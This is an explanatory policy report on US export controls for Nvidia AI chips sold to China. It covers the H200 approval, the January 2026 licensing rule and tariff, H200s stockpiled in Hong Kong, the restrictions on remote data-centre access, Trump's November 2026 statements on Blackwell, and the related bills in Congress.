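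The White House sent the refusal to the agencies in an internal message, and the only evidence for it is the account of three unnamed people. The refusal required no new rule, because a chip as powerful as the B30A already needed an export licence. According to Huang, Nvidia had not applied for one, so the White House was telling the agencies in advance what the answer to an application would be.

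Nvidia does not seem to have taken that answer as final. Two employees told The Information that the company was modifying the B30A's design in the hope that the administration would reconsider. Based on the chip's reported performance, Nvidia would have had to cut more than 80% of its computing power to get below 4,800, the main threshold for the licence requirement. The redesign therefore makes sense mainly as an attempt to produce a chip that the White House would agree to license.

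Huang gave a different explanation for the lack of Blackwell sales. At the Washington event in late October, he said that Trump had licensed Nvidia to ship chips to China but that China had blocked them: "they don't want Nvidia to be there right now." He said Nvidia had therefore sought no licences for its newest chips. On 31 October, he told reporters in South Korea that he still hoped to sell Blackwell in China but had no current plans to. A week later, the day after the B30A report, he said that there were no active discussions about such sales and that the decision depended on China changing its policy, according to *Nvidia says no active talks on selling Blackwell chip to China* (de Sa-Mota, 2025).

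Beijing did resist Nvidia's chips, and Huang had said in October that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% in 2022 to virtually zero. But Washington was also an obstacle, because it had not licensed any Blackwell chip for China. Huang also had good reason to blame Beijing in public, since he still needed Trump to change his mind.

Beijing had rejected the H20, but Chinese buyers might still have bought a better chip. Two people familiar with the Chinese market told Reuters in late October that China did not want to settle for the H20, because the chip was far behind Blackwell and China believed its own chipmakers could soon match it. One of them said buyers would still consider the B30A if Washington approved it.

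## The H200 approval and the Blackwell statements of 2026

### 8 December 2025: the H200, without Blackwell

On 8 December 2025, about a month after the White House reportedly refused to let Nvidia sell the B30A, Trump wrote on Truth Social that he had told Xi the United States would let Nvidia ship a different chip, the H200, "to approved customers in China, and other Countries". He added, "$25% will be paid to the United States of America." *Donald J. Trump Truth Social Post 04:29 PM EST 12/08/25* (TrumpDailyPosts, 2025) reproduces the post.

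Trump excluded Blackwell from the deal. He said Nvidia's American customers were already moving to Blackwell "and soon, Rubin, neither of which are part of this deal", as quoted in *Trump greenlights Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China*. Rubin is Nvidia's chip generation after Blackwell.

In the post, Trump complained that the Biden administration had made American companies spend billions on "degraded" products "that nobody wanted", and called this "a terrible idea". His criticism also applied to a scaled-down Blackwell, which he did not mention but had suggested selling four months earlier. The H200 was a full-strength chip from the previous generation, so selling it was closer to Bessent's idea of November.

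Trump had spent weeks discussing H200 exports with his advisers, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump's Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). In his post, he did not say who would pay the 25% or what it would apply to. A White House spokesperson later said it would be an import tax. The German broadcaster DW reported that the chips, which come from Taiwan, would enter the United States for a security review before going on to China.

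### How the January 2026 rule works

Nvidia still couldn't ship anything based on Trump's post alone. BIS changed its licensing policy on 13 January 2026, effective two days later, and said in its press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), that the rule followed Trump's announcement.

The rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), keeps the licence requirement. But BIS now reviews applications to export chips to China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both conditions, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second. The bandwidth limit covers a feature of the H20 that the TPP test alone had missed.

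To get case-by-case review, an exporter must also do the following:

1. Certify that sales to China will not delay US customers' orders for any of its advanced chips, or take factory capacity from similar or better chips meant for them.
2. Show that the computing power it has exported to China and Macau in that model is at most half of what it has shipped to US customers since the model went on sale.
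3. Confirm that no military, intelligence or weapons user will receive the chips or use them remotely.
4. Describe the buyer's physical security and customer screening, and list any planned remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
5. Have an independent American laboratory test samples from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

BIS can still refuse an application that meets all of these conditions.

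Unlike Trump's August offer, the approval limits the number of chips sold. Because the limit is based on all past US sales of a model, Nvidia began with an allowance built up since the H200's launch. That allowance will probably grow slowly, since Trump said American customers were moving to Blackwell.

The conditions on buyers are harder to enforce because they rely largely on information from the exporter and its customer, who both want the sale to go through. BIS said it would routinely check the certifications, but finding out remotely who is using a data centre in China is much harder than testing a chip in an American laboratory.

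The law firm Covington (2026) pointed out that the easier review applies only to exports from the United States. BIS still presumes denial for shipments from anywhere else, including Taiwan, where TSMC makes the H200. Nvidia therefore has to bring the chips into the United States first, where the laboratory tests them and the government collects the 25% tax.

Trump imposed the tax on 14 January in a proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), published in the Federal Register. He used section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, repairs, start-ups and several other domestic uses. The tariff falls on chips "not intended for use in the United States", according to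 *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026) by the law firm White & Case. The proclamation also rules out "drawback", the refund importers can often claim when they re-export goods, so Nvidia cannot recover the money when the chips leave for China.

Unlike the 15% share of H20 revenue, the tariff has a published legal basis, but the stated justification fits it poorly. The proclamation describes America's dependence on imported chips as a danger, but the tariff mainly affects chips that are only passing through the United States.

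### Where a half-strength Blackwell falls

A B200 cut to half strength would have a TPP of 18,000, which is below the new ceiling, but one cut by 30% would be above it. Getting under the ceiling would take a cut of about 42%, so only part of the 30% to 50% range Trump gave in August would be enough. Nvidia would also have to reduce the chip's memory bandwidth by nearly a fifth, from about 8,000 gigabytes a second to less than 6,500. The B30A, as reported, would exceed the ceiling.

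Even a chip that met both ceilings would fail other parts of the rule if Nvidia made it only for China. BIS limited the policy to chips that were "commercially available in the United States at the time of publication". The volume limit would also exclude the chip, because it caps sales to China at half of US sales, and a China-only chip would have no US sales. If Nvidia started selling a weakened Blackwell in the United States now, the chip would still have missed the January 2026 cut-off.

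A half-strength Blackwell could therefore pass the performance test and still face a presumption of denial, though BIS could change the rule as quickly as it wrote it.

### Few H200s reach China

Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. Beijing then restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies needed more computing power. Reuters reported in November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 in the preceding months.

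US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China. The stored chips had therefore probably cleared US export controls and needed only Beijing's approval.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. That figure cannot include all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, since they would have cost only $4,000 each, less than a fifth of the expected price of a B30A. The revenue is much more consistent with the reports of a few companies with about 10,000 chips each. The tariff on that quarter's sales would be at most about $600 million if customs officials valued the chips at their sale price.

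On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and that the company's forecast did not include any. AsiaOne noted that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Harvey Jones, the company's chair, speaking more generally of a world in which "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace".

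Beijing's restrictions are the most likely cause of the halt, since Nvidia had little reason to send more chips when hundreds of thousands were already in storage. Political pressure in Washington may have contributed. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* (2026) reported that the company's China sales were facing closer scrutiny. But Nvidia stopped while the January rule was still in force, so the halt doesn't show that the US government had withdrawn its approval.

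### Blackwells outside China

While H200 shipments were awaiting permission to enter China, some Chinese companies may have been using Blackwells elsewhere. *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in June that administration officials were worried about purchases through overseas subsidiaries. A company such as Alibaba could have a subsidiary in Singapore or Malaysia buy servers containing the chips.

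In May 2025, BIS said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the last days of the Biden administration. Because that rule had restated some older requirements, it was no longer clear which of them still applied. BIS issued guidance to clarify this on 31 May 2026. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, explained that an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company receives them.

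A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the guidance clarified requirements "that have been in place since 2023". If so, a subsidiary's purchase without a licence was already a violation before the guidance. The officials in Stanciuc's account feared that such purchases had been legal, which would affect any attempt to punish past sales. Either way, Chinese companies may have obtained full Blackwells during the months when Trump was saying that China could not have them.

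The January rule had also treated Chinese companies abroad more strictly than those at home. BIS would review an application from Alibaba case by case if the H200s were for a data centre in China, but would presume denial if they were for one in Malaysia. American officials can probably inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China, so security alone does not explain the difference very well.

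Companies can also use chips without buying them, by renting time on a data centre that someone else owns. On 16 November BIS filed a rule to restrict such rentals, which took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to release it.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 330 B200s or 760 H200s, which is a small part of a large AI data centre. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between sites.

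The rule also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence to keep serving Chinese customers. Morrison Foerster called the rule's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable", so the dispute over past access to Blackwells will probably continue.

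### The two statements of November 2026

Trump gave his clearest timetable for Blackwell sales while attending the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. He told Fox News that in two or three years he would say, "You can now sell Blackwells because they'll have something else," as quoted in *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years*. By "something else" he meant the successor to Blackwell that Nvidia was already developing.

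Trump would have little time to approve the sales himself, because two years from the interview is November 2028 and his term ends in January 2029. For most of the period he described, another president would make the decision. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Nvidia Could Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (2026) reported that he would approve the sales if he were still president. The earliest date he gave was two years later than the earliest in Bessent's November 2025 guess.

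Huang had resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, and the board reinstated him on 23 November, while Trump was making these statements. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled Huang to testify on 3 December.

On 29 November, as Trump returned to the White House, a reporter asked him whether China should have access to Blackwell. According to the Times of Oman, he replied, "No, they shouldn't have. No, not to Blackwell." He also said that Huang had two more chips coming "fairly soon" that would "make Blackwell obsolete".

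The two statements are compatible if the second applied only to the present. Under the Shenzhen timetable, China would not get Blackwell chips before late 2028, so a refusal in November 2026 does not conflict with it. Kommersant's *Трамп* (2026), a Russian newspaper report on the refusal, also notes that Trump had earlier been willing to allow sales once the chips were obsolete.

The statements are harder to reconcile if Trump meant that China should never have the chip. In Shenzhen, he gave newer chips as his reason for eventually selling Blackwell. Eleven days later, he predicted that newer chips would arrive soon but did not say that sales would follow. If Nvidia's next two products make Blackwell obsolete "fairly soon", his Shenzhen argument would support selling it earlier than he had suggested.

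Trump was probably refusing sales for now, without thinking of it as a change of policy. He gave a short answer to a short question, after talking mostly about Huang. But he did not repeat the two-to-three-year timetable, and it would be a mistake to treat that timetable as a commitment. Neither remark dealt with a scaled-down Blackwell.

### Congress tries to set the terms

Some members of Congress wanted to take part of this decision away from the president. Their first attempt was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The Senate included it in its version of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill. In November 2025 the White House urged lawmakers to drop it, and they left it out of the final bill. The January rule adopted a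 similar idea by requiring exporters to certify that American customers would not have to wait, but the administration can withdraw that requirement without Congress.

The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and let Congress block licences for other advanced chips. In July, WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, had secured the act's inclusion in the Senate's NDAA for fiscal 2027.

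By October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version of the defence bill. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the two versions. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president. EconoTimes reported on 19 November that the AI OVERWATCH Act had reached the negotiations over the bill.

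On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for "a slate of bills" to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), quoting Politico, said it was the first time he had done so. Lawmakers were trying to get the measures into the final defense bill, and his opposition could have made that much harder because his committee oversees export controls in the Senate.

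Trump's refusal on 29 November is consistent with the ban on Blackwell sales, but it was not an endorsement of the bill. He could want to keep the chip from China and still object to losing the power to make that decision himself. His White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, which would not have banned any chip outright.

The 18-month bar might not affect Trump's plans for Blackwell. If it became law at the end of December 2026 and Congress did not extend it, it would expire in mid-2028, several months before the earliest date he gave in Shenzhen. The power to block other licences would constrain him sooner, because it could cover chips like the H200 that he has already agreed to sell. He could veto the whole defence bill to stop it, as he vetoed another NDAA in December 2020, but Congress overrode that veto.
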